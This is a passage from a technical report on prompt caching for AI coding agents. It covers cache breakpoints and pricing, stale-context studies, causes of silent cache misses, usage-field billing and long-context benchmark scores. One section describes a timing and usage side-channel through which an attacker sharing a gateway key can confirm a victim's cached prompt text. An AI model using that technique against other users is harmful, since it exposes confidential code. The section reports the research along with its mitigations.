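### Implicit and explicit modes at OpenAI

On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI uses breakpoints too. In implicit mode, the default, the server places one at the end of the latest eligible message, usually the user's message or the last of a group of tool results. In explicit mode, it uses only the breakpoints the developer sets. In either mode, a request can write at most four cache entries.

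Implicit mode fails in the same way as Anthropic's automatic mode when the code stays the same and the question changes. *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes* (2026), a developer's July post on OpenAI's forum, describes a test that sent GPT-5.6 Sol a fixed text of about 3,900 tokens followed by a short question. When the developer repeated the prompt exactly, the server read 3,887 tokens from the cache. When only the question changed, the server read none and wrote the full prompt to the cache again. GPT-5.5 reused the fixed part in the same test.

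The developer's company was sending a 40,000-token data catalog ahead of each question. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, each new question cost about 25 cents in cache writes instead of 2 cents in reads. The developer reported a bug, but OpenAI's support staff said the change was deliberate. With an explicit breakpoint at the end of the fixed text, the server wrote that text to the cache once and read it for every later question. For a 300,000-token codebase on GPT-6.2 Astra, the same mistake would cost $6.00 per new question instead of $0.24.

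Two other habits cause cache misses on these models. If a session switches from implicit to explicit mode, the server checks only the explicit breakpoints and can overlook the existing cache entry. If a program appends text to an existing message, the old endpoint is now in the middle of that message, where implicit mode doesn't check. Putting the new text in a new message avoids this.

### Warming the cache in advance

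A program can write the code to the cache before the user asks anything, so the first question doesn't have to wait for the model to read the whole codebase. On Anthropic's interface, the program sends the same kind of zero-output request that keeps a cache alive, with a placeholder message such as "warmup". The breakpoint must be on the last block of code, because a stored entry that includes the placeholder won't match any real question.

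OpenAI's `prewarm` option does the same for GPT-5.6 and later. On GPT-5.5, which has no explicit breakpoints, the developer in the forum thread found that a small warm-up request with the same prefix made the prefix reusable. Later requests read about 93% of their prompt tokens from the cache.

### When the assistant edits a file it has cached

Unlike a book or a contract, a codebase is something the assistant has to change. Suppose the assistant edits a file 100,000 tokens into the 300,000-token codebase. The program that builds the prompt can update the cached copy, or leave it alone and add the change at the end as a diff, which lists the lines removed and added. The table shows what the code costs on the next request to Opus 5.5.

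| After the edit | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update the file; one breakpoint after all the code | 0 | 300,000 | $1.50 |
| Update the file; breakpoint just before it | 100,000 | 200,000 | $1.02 |
| Update the file; it is in the last 30,000 tokens, with a breakpoint before them | 270,000 | 30,000 | $0.20 |
| Add a 1,000-token diff at the end | 300,000 | 1,000 | $0.07 |

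The diff costs half a cent, and the rest of that row is the cost of the normal cache read. Updating the file in place also forces the server to rewrite the session history that follows the code, which adds about 12 cents at the twentieth request of the example session.

If the agent makes ten edits in 40 requests and the program reloads the code with a single breakpoint each time, the code costs $18.24 instead of $3.84. With diffs, it costs less than $4.

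When the agent makes an edit itself, the program may not need to add anything, because the tool call that made the change is already in the history. Edits from outside the session need a diff, whether they come from the developer, an automatic formatter, a `git pull` or another agent.

The third row of the table supports ordering files by how often they change. A developer can rank files by number of recent commits and put those with the most last. The order must stay fixed, because recalculating the ranking every morning would rearrange the prefix. However, this layout separates related files, which may make the code harder for a model to follow.

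### When to rebuild the prefix

As diffs accumulate, the prompt gets longer and its copy of the code gets further out of date. At some point it makes sense to load the current files and drop the diffs. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, give a rule for when removing text from the middle of a prompt saves money. Removing B tokens saves their read price on each of the R requests still to come. In exchange, the S tokens after the change lose their discount once. Using r for the read price as before, removal pays when

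R × r × B > (1 − r) × S

In their example, an agent deletes 1,000 tokens of old output that has 5,000 tokens after it, at r = 0.1. The deletion saves money only if more than 45 requests remain. The rule assumes that the agent takes the same steps whether or not it deletes the output.

Anthropic and OpenAI charge w instead of 1 to write those tokens to the cache again, so for a cached codebase the right-hand side becomes (w − r) × S. On Opus 5.5 with the 5-minute lifetime, rebuilding saves money when R is more than 24 × S/B. If the diffs total 10,000 tokens and there are 200,000 tokens from the start of the first edited file in the prompt to the end of the code, rebuilding saves money after 480 requests, more than ten times the median session of 42 calls.

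So cost alone almost never justifies rebuilding in the middle of a session. It is better to rebuild when the cache has already expired, for example first thing in the morning or after a long break. The program has to do a full write then anyway, and writing the current files costs no more than writing the old ones. *Callo* (2026), a paper on serving requests that miss the cache, argues that agents append to their history because caching makes that affordable, not because their work requires it.

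### Whether the old text misleads the model

Good evidence shows that old text left in a prompt can mislead models, though little of it comes from cached codebases. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) built 40 tasks from questions whose answers depend on facts in several documents. They changed a fact in the files, let the agent read it, and then restored the original, so the agent's history contained a wrong fact while the file on disk was right. When the files were not changed this way, all three models answered every question correctly.

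| What the agent received after the file changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 37.5% | 60% |
| A notice that the file had changed | 65% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| A diff, which it had to fetch before answering | 90% | 77.5% | 95% |
| The old text corrected or removed by the program | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The notice helped mainly when it led the agent to reopen the file. In the GLM 5.2 runs, agents that saw the notice and reopened the file were right in 17 of 18 cases, while those that saw it but didn't reopen the file were right in 2 of 8. Correcting the old text also used fewer tokens than the other three methods, but Liu and colleagues counted total tokens, which doesn't show what breaking a cached prefix costs. The agents also had no shell or tests. A coding agent that relies on an old function signature will often find out when it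 runs the tests, but an assistant that only answers questions has no such check.

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, reports better results for corrections added at the end of the prompt, using open-weight models that are small by current standards. The prompts contained a rule and a value, such as an order's status, that determined the right action. When Li updated only the stored keys and values for the status, the models kept acting on the old status, because they had already reached a conclusion while reading the prompt and the stored state of later tokens contained it. Adding a line at the end with the new value fixed the decision almost every time. Stating the value plainly worked as well as explicitly overriding the old one, but telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered the score from about 1.0 to 0.81. However, a single changed value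 is a much easier case than a refactored module.

Studies of instruction files, the project notes that agents load at the start of a session, come closer to everyday coding. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that used floating-point arithmetic for money because an outdated rule called for it, even though the existing code used integer cents. The paper proposes a sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code when the code and documentation disagree. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) found that an outdated line mattered only when the task led the agent to what the line described. No agent looked in the outdated location when a bug report named the right file, but some started in the wrong folder when the report was vaguer.

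For a cached codebase, this suggests that old copies of files the task never touches are mostly harmless, and that the risk is greatest for files people are currently working on. A reasonable approach is to add diffs that name the file and show the new lines, say in the standing instructions that later text replaces earlier text, and have the agent reopen a file before editing it. Adding a fresh copy of a 5,000-token file costs 2.5 cents, so after several edits to one file it is better to add the whole file again than another diff.

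### What silently breaks a match

A cache miss produces no error, only a higher bill and a slower answer. These are common causes:

- A clock or a random identifier near the top of the prompt. The date alone is usually enough, and anything more precise belongs in the current request.
- Files or data in an unstable order. A program should sort the files by a fixed rule, and Anthropic warns that some languages, such as Swift and Go, randomize the order of keys when they write JSON, the data format of the requests.
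- A directory tree at the top, such as the one Repomix writes. Adding or renaming a single file changes the tree and invalidates all the code after it.
- Adding, removing or reordering tools. Tools come first, so this invalidates everything. OpenAI lets a developer keep the full list and restrict which tools the model may call. Some Claude models accept a new tool in a later message.
- Changing the reasoning settings. Both companies turn these settings into text that the model reads, and on some models that text comes before the code. On supported models, a developer can instead change the reasoning effort with a later message.
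- Switching Claude's fast mode on or off, which invalidates the system prompt and the messages.
- Switching models. One model can't use another's stored state, so sending a single hard question about the 300,000-token codebase from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 adds a $3.00 write.
- Heavy traffic. OpenAI keeps cached state on individual machines, and above about 15 requests per minute it may send some requests to a machine that doesn't have it.

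To study how often developers make such mistakes, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Silent and Costly*, searched 148,947 merged code changes from ten popular open-source agents and found 120 that fixed a caching defect. The paper will appear at ICSE 2027, a leading software engineering conference, according to Cross (2026) in *LLM Agents Lose Millions to Silent Prompt Cache Flaws*.

| Cause | Defects | Example |
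| --- | --- | --- |
| Code enables caching only for certain model names | 37 | Cline stopped caching a Gemini model after its name changed |
| Program misreads the usage figures | 23 | Cline always showed zero cache writes for two providers |
| Each call rebuilds the prefix differently | 15 | Hermes-Agent reassembled its system prompt every turn, raising costs by about 75% |
| Prefix contains a value that changes | 13 | Goose put the current time in its system prompt |
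| Same content, different bytes | 10 | Hermes-Agent generated random identifiers for tool calls |
| Provider rejects the cache marker | 10 | Nanobot sent Anthropic's markers to models that don't support them |
| A later turn rewrites earlier history | 9 | OpenClaw removed old images after three turns |
| Marker on a message that changes | 3 | |

Of the 120 defects, 108 raised no error. In 22 of those 108, caching worked but the program reported the wrong token counts, which would have misled a developer who checked them.

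Zhang and colleagues then built CacheLint, a program that checks source code for these mistakes. It found 94 of the 120 known defects, with 38 false alarms. These results overstate how well it would do on new code, because the researchers derived its rules from the same defects. On 571 other projects, it raised 37 warnings, 32 of them correct, but the number of defects it missed is unknown. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the reported defects by the time of writing, including one in Anthropic's official .NET library.

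CacheLint checks one place in the code at a time, so it can't detect a prefix that changes between calls. It missed all 24 known defects of that kind. A program that packs a codebase into a prompt is more likely to have this kind of defect than any other. The simplest way to check for it is to save two consecutive prompts to disk and find the first byte where they differ.

### How much of the prompt to cache

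In *Don't Break the Cache*, released in early 2026, Lumer and colleagues compared three caching strategies against a baseline without caching. Their agents answered research questions by searching the web, with a 10,000-token system prompt. They ran 40 sessions for each combination of model and strategy, inserting random identifiers into the prompt to stop the cache from matching beyond chosen points. The table gives the percentage reductions in cost and in the wait for the first token. A negative number means a longer wait.

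| Model | Whole prompt: cost / wait | System prompt only: cost / wait | All but tool results: cost / wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.3 / 9.5 | 81.4 / 10.5 | 79.6 / 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8 / 21.8 | 78.5 / 22.9 | 78.1 / 20.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3 / 6.0 | 41.4 / 6.1 | 27.8 / −2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 47.8 / −8.8 | 45.9 / 30.9 | 46.8 / 28.1 |

With the best strategy for each model, caching cut costs by 41% to 80%. The choice of strategy made little difference to cost except on Gemini, but on GPT-4o, caching the whole prompt increased the wait before an answer started by 8.8%. The researchers suggest that writing tool results to the cache took more time than later reads saved, and they recommend caching only the stable part of the prompt. The reported savings exclude the cost of first writing the system prompt to the cache, which the researchers recorded separately during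 warm-up.

The study's advice to leave the history out of the cache doesn't apply well to coding agents. In the study's sessions, the system prompt made up most of the reusable text. In the 40-request coding session above, the history adds up to about a million input tokens, which cost $4.06 without caching and $0.45 with it. That saving is nearly as large as the whole cost of the cached code. The study also used older models and no coding tasks. Its test of longer system prompts found larger savings, 89% for GPT-5.2 and 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the longest prompt was 50,000 tokens, only a sixth of the example codebase.

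### Who can share a cache, and what an outsider can learn

Caching leaves a processed form of a company's code, which is often confidential, on the provider's servers. Anthropic keeps this processed form and the hashes of the content only in memory, and deletes them promptly after the chosen cache lifetime ends. OpenAI encrypts any cached state that it moves to the machine's storage, keeps it for at most 24 hours and doesn't let customers clear it earlier. The provider's general data policy covers any other record of the requests.

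Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI shares caches between organizations. Anthropic also separates caches by workspace, except on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, so if only one team may see a repository, giving that team its own workspace keeps its cache separate. On OpenAI's API, using a different `prompt_cache_key` for each user or team helps prevent one from testing what another has cached.

Someone who shares a cache with a victim can send a guess at the victim's prompt and see whether it matches, because a cached prompt gets a faster answer and often a usage figure that shows the cache read. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) used response times to check whether providers shared caches between customers, and found that some did. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, says that most providers have since separated customers' caches. In tests in late 2025, Fahey found no sharing between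 accounts that used OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks directly.

The sharing reappeared when Fahey sent requests through OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests under its own credentials, so all of those customers look like one organization to the provider. On Groq, every test prompt from one OpenRouter account produced a cache read for another, compared with 4.8% on OpenAI. When each account used its own provider key through OpenRouter, the sharing stopped.

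In August 2026, Sun, Cai and colleagues confirmed the problem on a larger scale in *KeyPooling*. They found cache reads across accounts for 12 of 28 widely used models on OpenRouter. One model showed no sharing on the route they tested, and tests of the other 15 were inconclusive or not done. All five open-source gateways they ran had the same weakness when customers shared a provider key, which is the default setup.

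An attacker can learn only a limited amount, because the guess must match the victim's prompt exactly from the first token. A stranger can't read out a codebase, but someone who has a leaked copy of the code could check whether a customer is using that exact text. The attacker can predict the start of the prompt, because public agents such as Claude Code and Cursor begin with thousands of predictable tokens. On one route, Sun and colleagues also recovered hidden text one word at a time, though it was only eight words long and each word was one of four known options. A company that handles confidential code can avoid this exposure by using the provider directly or by supplying its own key to the gateway. A company that runs its own gateway can give each customer a separate cache after the shared public instructions, which the researchers estimate would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

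## Checking cache reuse and the bill in real use

The token counts that come back with each answer show whether the server is reusing a cached codebase.

### Reading the usage fields

Anthropic's API returns four counts and bills each kind of token at its own price. Anthropic gives the counts for two requests about the full text of *Pride and Prejudice*. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices they cost:

| Field | First request | Cost | Second request | Cost |
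| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `input_tokens` (fresh input) | 21 | $0.0001 | 21 | $0.0001 |
| `cache_creation_input_tokens` (writes) | 188,086 | $0.9404 | 0 | $0 |
| `cache_read_input_tokens` (reads) | 0 | $0 | 188,086 | $0.0376 |
| `output_tokens` | 393 | $0.0079 | 393 | $0.0079 |
| Total | | $0.9484 | | $0.0456 |

The hit rate is the read count divided by the sum of the three input counts. It is 0% for the first request, 99.99% for the second and 50% for the two together. A session that starts with an empty cache must write its prefix once, so if the prompt is nearly all prefix, the best possible rate is about 67% over three requests, 90% over ten and 97.5% over forty. The rate for several requests uses their total tokens, because averaging the percentages would give a 2,000-token request as much weight as a 300,000-token one.

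A higher hit rate can also come with a higher bill. In the 40-request example from the cost calculations, the session with the whole codebase has a 97.3% hit rate and costs $4.60, while the session with a 20,000-token selection has a 96.3% hit rate and costs $1.02.

In OpenAI's fields, by contrast, `input_tokens` is the total, and `cached_tokens` and `cache_write_tokens` are parts of it, so a user in the forum thread *GPT-5.6 Luna costs ~96% more than GPT-5.4 mini* subtracted both to get the fresh input. But another user, in *Question about GPT-5.6 API cache read/write token billing*, posted a request with 4,583 prompt tokens, of which 3,945 counted as cached and 4,580 as written, so the subtraction gives −3,942. OpenAI says that it bills each input token at only one of the three rates, so some tokens must appear in both counts but be billed only once. A program that estimates costs from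 these fields should check for a negative remainder and compare its totals with the provider's billing page.

In Claude Code, the `/usage` command shows a session's token counts and estimates their cost at list prices, though Anthropic warns that the estimate may differ from the bill. Claude Code also logs each session under `~/.claude/projects`, with the token counts for every turn. In *Where your Claude Code bill actually goes*, the developer wartzar-bee multiplied those counts by the published prices to get the cost of each turn in 66 sessions.

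### The bill for an average session

SyFI's *TraceLab*, a public dataset from the University of Washington, contains logs from 8,058 Claude Code and Codex sessions that 52 users recorded between September 2025 and July 2026. The servers read 109.2 billion of the 114.2 billion input tokens, or 95.6%, from a cache.

The average Claude Code session in the dataset made 57 calls. The table prices that session's tokens at the rates for Opus 4.8, the most used Claude model in the data, and for Opus 5.5. TraceLab combines Claude's fresh input and cache writes into one count, and the table prices that whole count as 5-minute writes.

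| Part of the bill | Tokens | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cache reads | 12.4 million | $6.20 | $2.48 |
| New input | 620,000 | $3.88 | $3.10 |
| Output | 48,000 | $1.20 | $0.96 |
| Total | | $11.28 | $6.54 |

At Opus 4.8's prices, cache reads make up 55% of the bill, the largest share, even though each cached token costs a tenth of the input price. This is because the session reads 20 cached tokens for each new one and more than 250 for each token of output. In *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which covers the dataset's first 4,265 sessions, cache reads made up 59.5% of an estimated $40,431 in spending, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%.

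Cache reads cost more in total than writes only when the ratio of read tokens to written tokens exceeds w/r, the write price divided by the read price. That threshold was 12.5 for Opus 4.8 and is 25 for Opus 5.5 and 50 for Fable 5.2, equivalent to hit rates of 92.6%, 96.2% and 98%. Claude Code's hit rate in TraceLab is 95.2%, so at Opus 5.5's prices its new input costs more than its reads, while at Opus 4.8's prices the reads cost more. The whole-codebase example has a hit rate of 97.3%, above the Opus 5.5 threshold, and its reads cost $2.58 against $1.78 for writes.

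Hit rates in other logs are similar, though the settings differ. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a far larger sample from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study, compares Claude Opus with GLM, an open-weight model run on the company's own servers. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) covers a smaller trace from November.

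| Source | Sample | Input read from cache |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TraceLab | 8,058 Claude Code and Codex sessions | 95.6% |
| Liu, Qiu and colleagues | 13.5 million Copilot sessions, one week of June 2026, US only | about 90% |
| *Inference Economics*, Opus | 15.31 billion prompt tokens | 99.3% |
| *Inference Economics*, GLM | 900 million prompt tokens | 86.4% |
| *Re-Reading Is Not Free* | about 1 billion tokens | 95.1% |

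The Opus prompts in the enterprise study averaged 480,000 tokens, longer than the example codebase with its history. Caching cut the bill for those prompts by 88.6%. At Opus 5.5's prices, cache reads would still make up about three quarters of the remaining bill.

These agents did not start with a whole codebase in the prompt. In the Copilot data, conversation history made up 48% of the average prompt, function-call messages 28%, and the system prompt 14%. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, agents read an average of 70,000 cached tokens per turn in the first tenth of a session and 372,000 in the last. An agent that loads 300,000 tokens of code at the start pays for the long prompt from the second call, so these averages predict its bill poorly. They are better evidence of how reliably caches work and what breaks them.

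### Why the same task can cost twice as much

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from 2025 four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. On average, a task's most expensive run cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. Most of the tokens were input. They looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that cache reads were the largest cost in every phase of the work, but costs spiked on calls that added something new, such as a file or a test log.

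Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost and found that accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next, then leveled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. The agents found files by searching, so the study doesn't show whether having all the code in the prompt would have prevented the repeated viewing.

The cost of a task is also hard to predict. The estimates of how long a task would take a developer were only weakly related to token use, and 6.7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. The models did little better when Bai and colleagues let them inspect the repository and predict their own token use. The models' predictions were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39.

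The hit rate would be high even in many of those wasted runs, because an agent that rereads its history in a loop gets nearly all of it from the cache. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) uses a more informative measure, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. Developers comparing prompt layouts should track that figure too.

### What pauses cost

Much of the new input in these bills is old text that the server processes again. In TraceLab, a user's message to Claude Code adds 1,343 tokens to the context on average, but the server processes 51,551 tokens as new on that call. One call in seven follows a user's message, and those calls account for about two thirds of Claude Code's new input. Some of them open a session and have nothing to reuse. For the rest, Zhu and colleagues found that cache misses begin when a pause exceeds five minutes.

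*TokTier* (2026), a paper on serving agents, includes a recount of TraceLab's first release by pause length. The last column applies each share to the 300,000-token codebase on Opus 5.5.

| Pause before the call | Average share read from cache | Cost of the code on that call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 minute | 96% | $0.12 |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 93% | $0.16 |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 70% | $0.49 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 58% | $0.66 |
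| Over an hour | 17% | $1.26 |

The Copilot caches disappeared sooner. When the user replied within two minutes, the median hit rate on the next call was 95% or more. It was about 70% after two to ten minutes and close to zero after longer pauses. When the model changed, only 8% of the prompt was still in the cache. Many of these switches followed errors or rate limits, so users often had little control over them.

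Requesty, a company that sells routing between model providers, reported that rebuilding expired caches accounted for 23.1% of its customers' spending on Claude for coding in October and November 2026, compared with 9.3% for GPT models. The company has a commercial interest in showing that caches need managing, so its figures need an independent check.

TraceLab gives an upper limit on what pauses cost: 16.2% of spending for Claude Code and 8.5% for Codex, at June 2026 list prices. For each call after a user's message, Zhu and colleagues counted only the growth in context as new tokens and repriced the rest as cache reads. At Opus 5.5's rates, the share for the same Claude Code tokens is about 23%, almost exactly Requesty's figure. The share is higher because read prices have fallen faster than write prices, so each cache rebuild makes up more of a smaller bill. At GPT-6.1 Sol's rates, the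 share for the Codex tokens is 16%, well above Requesty's 9.3%. Part of that gap may be because most of the Codex sessions used GPT-5.5 or older models, which lacked the guaranteed 30-minute cache lifetime of OpenAI's current models.

A longer cache lifetime would avoid most of these misses. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, a server that discards caches after one idle minute can reach a hit rate of 85.4%. The rate rises to about 94% with five minutes and 98.6% with an hour. Going from five minutes to an hour takes about 2.7 times as much storage for idle sessions, which helps explain why providers charge more for the longer lifetime.

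### Finding the misses that nobody intended

Pauses and model switches are easy to spot in a log, but some cache misses come from software between the agent and the model. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents on the same job, using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash through the hosting service Ollama Cloud. The job cost $0.08 per run with an agent called pi and $1.86 with Claude Code. The service read 92% to 98% of pi's input from its cache, but only 2% to 11% of Claude Code's. At pi's hit rate, Claude Code's run would have cost $0.20, so most of the difference came from the cache.

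None of Claude Code's 338 requests read more than half of its prompt from the cache. When the same agent used the newer V4.1 Flash, 296 of 303 requests did. Lawrence had earlier traced a similar loss of cache reuse to a gateway, a program that forwards requests to providers, which translated Claude Code's requests into another format. LiteLLM, which makes a widely used gateway, has described an update that broke caching for Claude on Amazon Bedrock. So the hit rate needs checking again after any change to the agent, gateway, provider or model, even if the prompt is the same.

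Yang and colleagues find these failures in logs by counting a request as a cache break when its cached tokens come to less than half of the previous request's prompt. This rule suits ordinary sessions but is too lenient for a cached codebase. If the server reuses 300,000 tokens of code and rebuilds 57,000 tokens of history, the request is still 84% cached, so the rule doesn't flag it. A threshold of 95% of the previous prompt would catch it. The developer can set aside breaks that follow a pause, a model switch or a summary of the history, then look for faults in the rest. For its own models, OpenAI also offers a diagnostic that compares a response with an earlier one and gives a reason for the miss.

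Willison quotes a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team, who wrote in February 2026 that the team runs alerts on its cache hit rate and declares an incident when the rate is too low. A high rate lowers costs and lets the company offer subscribers more generous limits. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase raised its hit rate from 5% to 60%. Coinbase says that this increase, together with routing tasks to different models, halved its bill, so it is unclear how much caching saved by itself.

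### Whether saving tokens made the answers worse

The coding editor Cursor cut its users' token costs by 7% by changing how it builds prompts, according to Katz, O'Keefe and Yee (2026) in *Improved token efficiency for longer agent runs*. It removed about 66% of its system prompt, mostly instructions that newer models no longer needed. It also stopped sending the full definitions of rarely used tools, which removed 60% of the tokens in its built-in tool descriptions. For OpenAI's models since GPT-5.6, it added explicit cache breakpoints after the stable parts of the prompt.

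Cursor reports no loss of quality. When it chose which tools to leave out, it tested several configurations on real users and tracked cost, waiting time, tool-call errors and how much people used the agent. These measures would show if the agent had become noticeably worse, but they don't directly test whether its code is correct.

Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 show how such a change can go wrong. Users complained for weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks." Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, all meant to save time or tokens:

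- On 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced the bug, described earlier, that kept deleting old reasoning from resumed sessions.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. A later test found that this lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

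Only the bug involved caching, and it did harm by removing text from the prompt. Anthropic says its API was unaffected. Anthropic's usual tests missed all of this at first, which is more worrying for anyone who trims prompts. The bug passed human and automated code reviews as well as automated tests, and weeks of internal testing of the word limits showed no drop in quality.

A separate dispute concerned the cache lifetime, which Claude Code had moved to one hour in February and returned to five minutes in early March. daily.dev's *Cache TTL silently regressed from 1h to 5m around early March 2026* summarizes a user's analysis of 119,866 calls from two machines. The user dated the change to 6–8 March and estimated that it raised costs by 20% to 32%. Another developer, recca0120, found the same change in 95 days of personal logs. Those logs also showed five days from 9 April in which every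 call by a subagent (a helper that Claude Code starts for part of a task) used the five-minute lifetime.

Anthropic did shorten the cache lifetime but said this should not raise costs, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Adjusts Claude Code Cache Settings Amid User Quota Issues*, a summary of press coverage. Both sides could be right about different sessions. By the earlier arithmetic on lifetimes, the change made sessions without long pauses and subagents that finish quickly cheaper, but it made a session with a single fifteen-minute break more expensive. The analyses measured costs and lifetimes, so they are not evidence that the shorter lifetime made the model's answers worse. The deletion bug overlapped with the dispute and also used up allowances, so it is hard to say how much the shorter lifetime contributed to allowances running out faster.

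Claude Code now keeps caches for an hour for subscribers and for five minutes for people who pay through an API key, according to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*. API customers can extend this to an hour by setting the environment variable `ENABLE_PROMPT_CACHING_1H=1`.

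## How accurately models read and change code in very long prompts

To use a cached codebase, a coding assistant must be able to find stated facts, understand what a piece of code does, connect code in different files, and produce changes that pass the tests. Scores for finding stated facts rose quickly in 2026, and companies quote them when they advertise million-token windows, but they are a poor guide to the other three abilities. In a 2025 test, one model answered questions about code roughly equally well at every prompt length it could take, while the share of bugs it fixed fell by 90% as prompts grew longer.

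### Finding a stated fact

In early tests, researchers hid a sentence in a long document and asked the model to find it. Around the same time, *Lost in the Middle* (2023) showed that models did much worse when the relevant text was in the middle of the prompt than near either end. Companies have long since replaced the models in those studies. In 2025 the search-database company Chroma described a more general decline, known as context rot, in which output quality falls steadily as the input grows.

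Many developers turned such results into a rule that a coding agent becomes unreliable once its context window is about 40% full. Grabowski (2026), in *The Spec Growth Engine*, cites both studies as support for giving agents less text, but calls the 40% figure a rule of thumb that varies with the model and the task. A percentage is also an odd unit for this limit, because the same model would reach it at 80,000 tokens with a 200,000-token window and at 400,000 tokens with a million-token window.

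OpenAI's MRCR v2 test is harder than finding one out-of-place sentence in a prompt. The prompt is a long chat in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, and the model has to reproduce one particular reply. In the version companies usually report, eight of the requests are nearly identical, and the model might be asked for the sixth of those replies. The score measures how closely its text matches the original, so 78% is an average similarity, not the share of questions answered correctly.

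| Model | Prompt length | MRCR v2 score | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% | March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 78.3% | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% | September 2026 |

The Opus 4.6 score comes from Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. A blog survey, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), gives the GPT-5.4 and Gemini figures and a slightly lower one for Opus, 76%. OpenAI published the last two rows when it launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's range includes prompts half as long as Anthropic's, and these shorter prompts are probably easier, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

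On prompts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, the range that includes a 300,000-token codebase, GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5%. OpenAI reports the best score at any reasoning effort, so a developer who runs either model at low effort may get worse results.

A high score applies only to the prompt lengths tested. GPT-5.2 scored an almost perfect 98.2% on prompts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but it accepted at most 256,000. The weakness of OpenAI's models on longer prompts became visible only with GPT-5.4, which accepted a million tokens.

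MRCR v2 also tests only copying. The right answer appears word for word in the prompt, and the model has to pick it out from seven similar passages. A model can answer "What is the default timeout for the payment service?" by copying, but not "What happens to an open order when the payment call times out?", because no line of the code states the answer.

### Understanding what code does

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares how well models copy code with how well they understand it. If the prompt contains a quicksort function, for example, copying means reproducing its lines, and understanding means predicting the sorted list it returns.

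They put one function among 20 to 80 unrelated ones and moved it through 11 positions in the prompt. The models then had to do one of three things with it:

- reproduce the function exactly
- predict its output (or an input that would give a certain output), using short Python functions from a benchmark called CRUXEval
- predict the output of a function from SemTrace, a test they designed so that a model can't guess

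A SemTrace function takes a number x and fills a list using 4 to 10 lines, such as `arr[0] = x - 43` and `arr[2] = x - 65`, in random order. The model has to get the whole list right. The arithmetic is easy, but nothing in the code follows a familiar pattern. The table shows how much accuracy the median model lost when the function moved from the best position in the prompt to the worst.

| Task | Median loss, relative to the best position |
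| --- | --- |
| Reproduce the function | 2.4% |
| Predict the output, CRUXEval | 53.4% |
| Predict the output, SemTrace | 92.7% |

Longer prompts lowered accuracy even when the function was in the best position. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B got 85% of SemTrace functions right with no other code in the prompt. With 80 other functions, its accuracy was 53 points lower in the worst position than in the best, a 91% relative drop. This implies that it scored about 58% in the best position and 5% in the worst.

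CRUXEval looks easier because models can guess. Štorek and colleagues deleted lines from its functions and asked models for the original output. When they ran the damaged functions in Python, accuracy fell 76 points after one line was deleted. The language models still kept about 40% of their accuracy on output prediction with half the lines deleted. They had evidently recognized a common pattern and filled in the rest. That often works on conventional code, but a model can't fill in a project's unusual business rules from its training.

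GPT-4.1 was the exception, with nearly perfect SemTrace scores in every position. The researchers suspected that it had memorized two-digit arithmetic and only needed to find each line. With four-digit numbers, its accuracy fell by up to 31 points in the middle of the prompt. Harder sums might also cause more arithmetic errors, but those alone wouldn't depend on where the function is.

These experiments used prompts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, at most about a twentieth of the example codebase. The six main models, from 2024 and early 2025, also don't reason at length before answering. Current assistants can, and writing out the steps should help with a task like tracing a function.

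#### Questions about whole repositories

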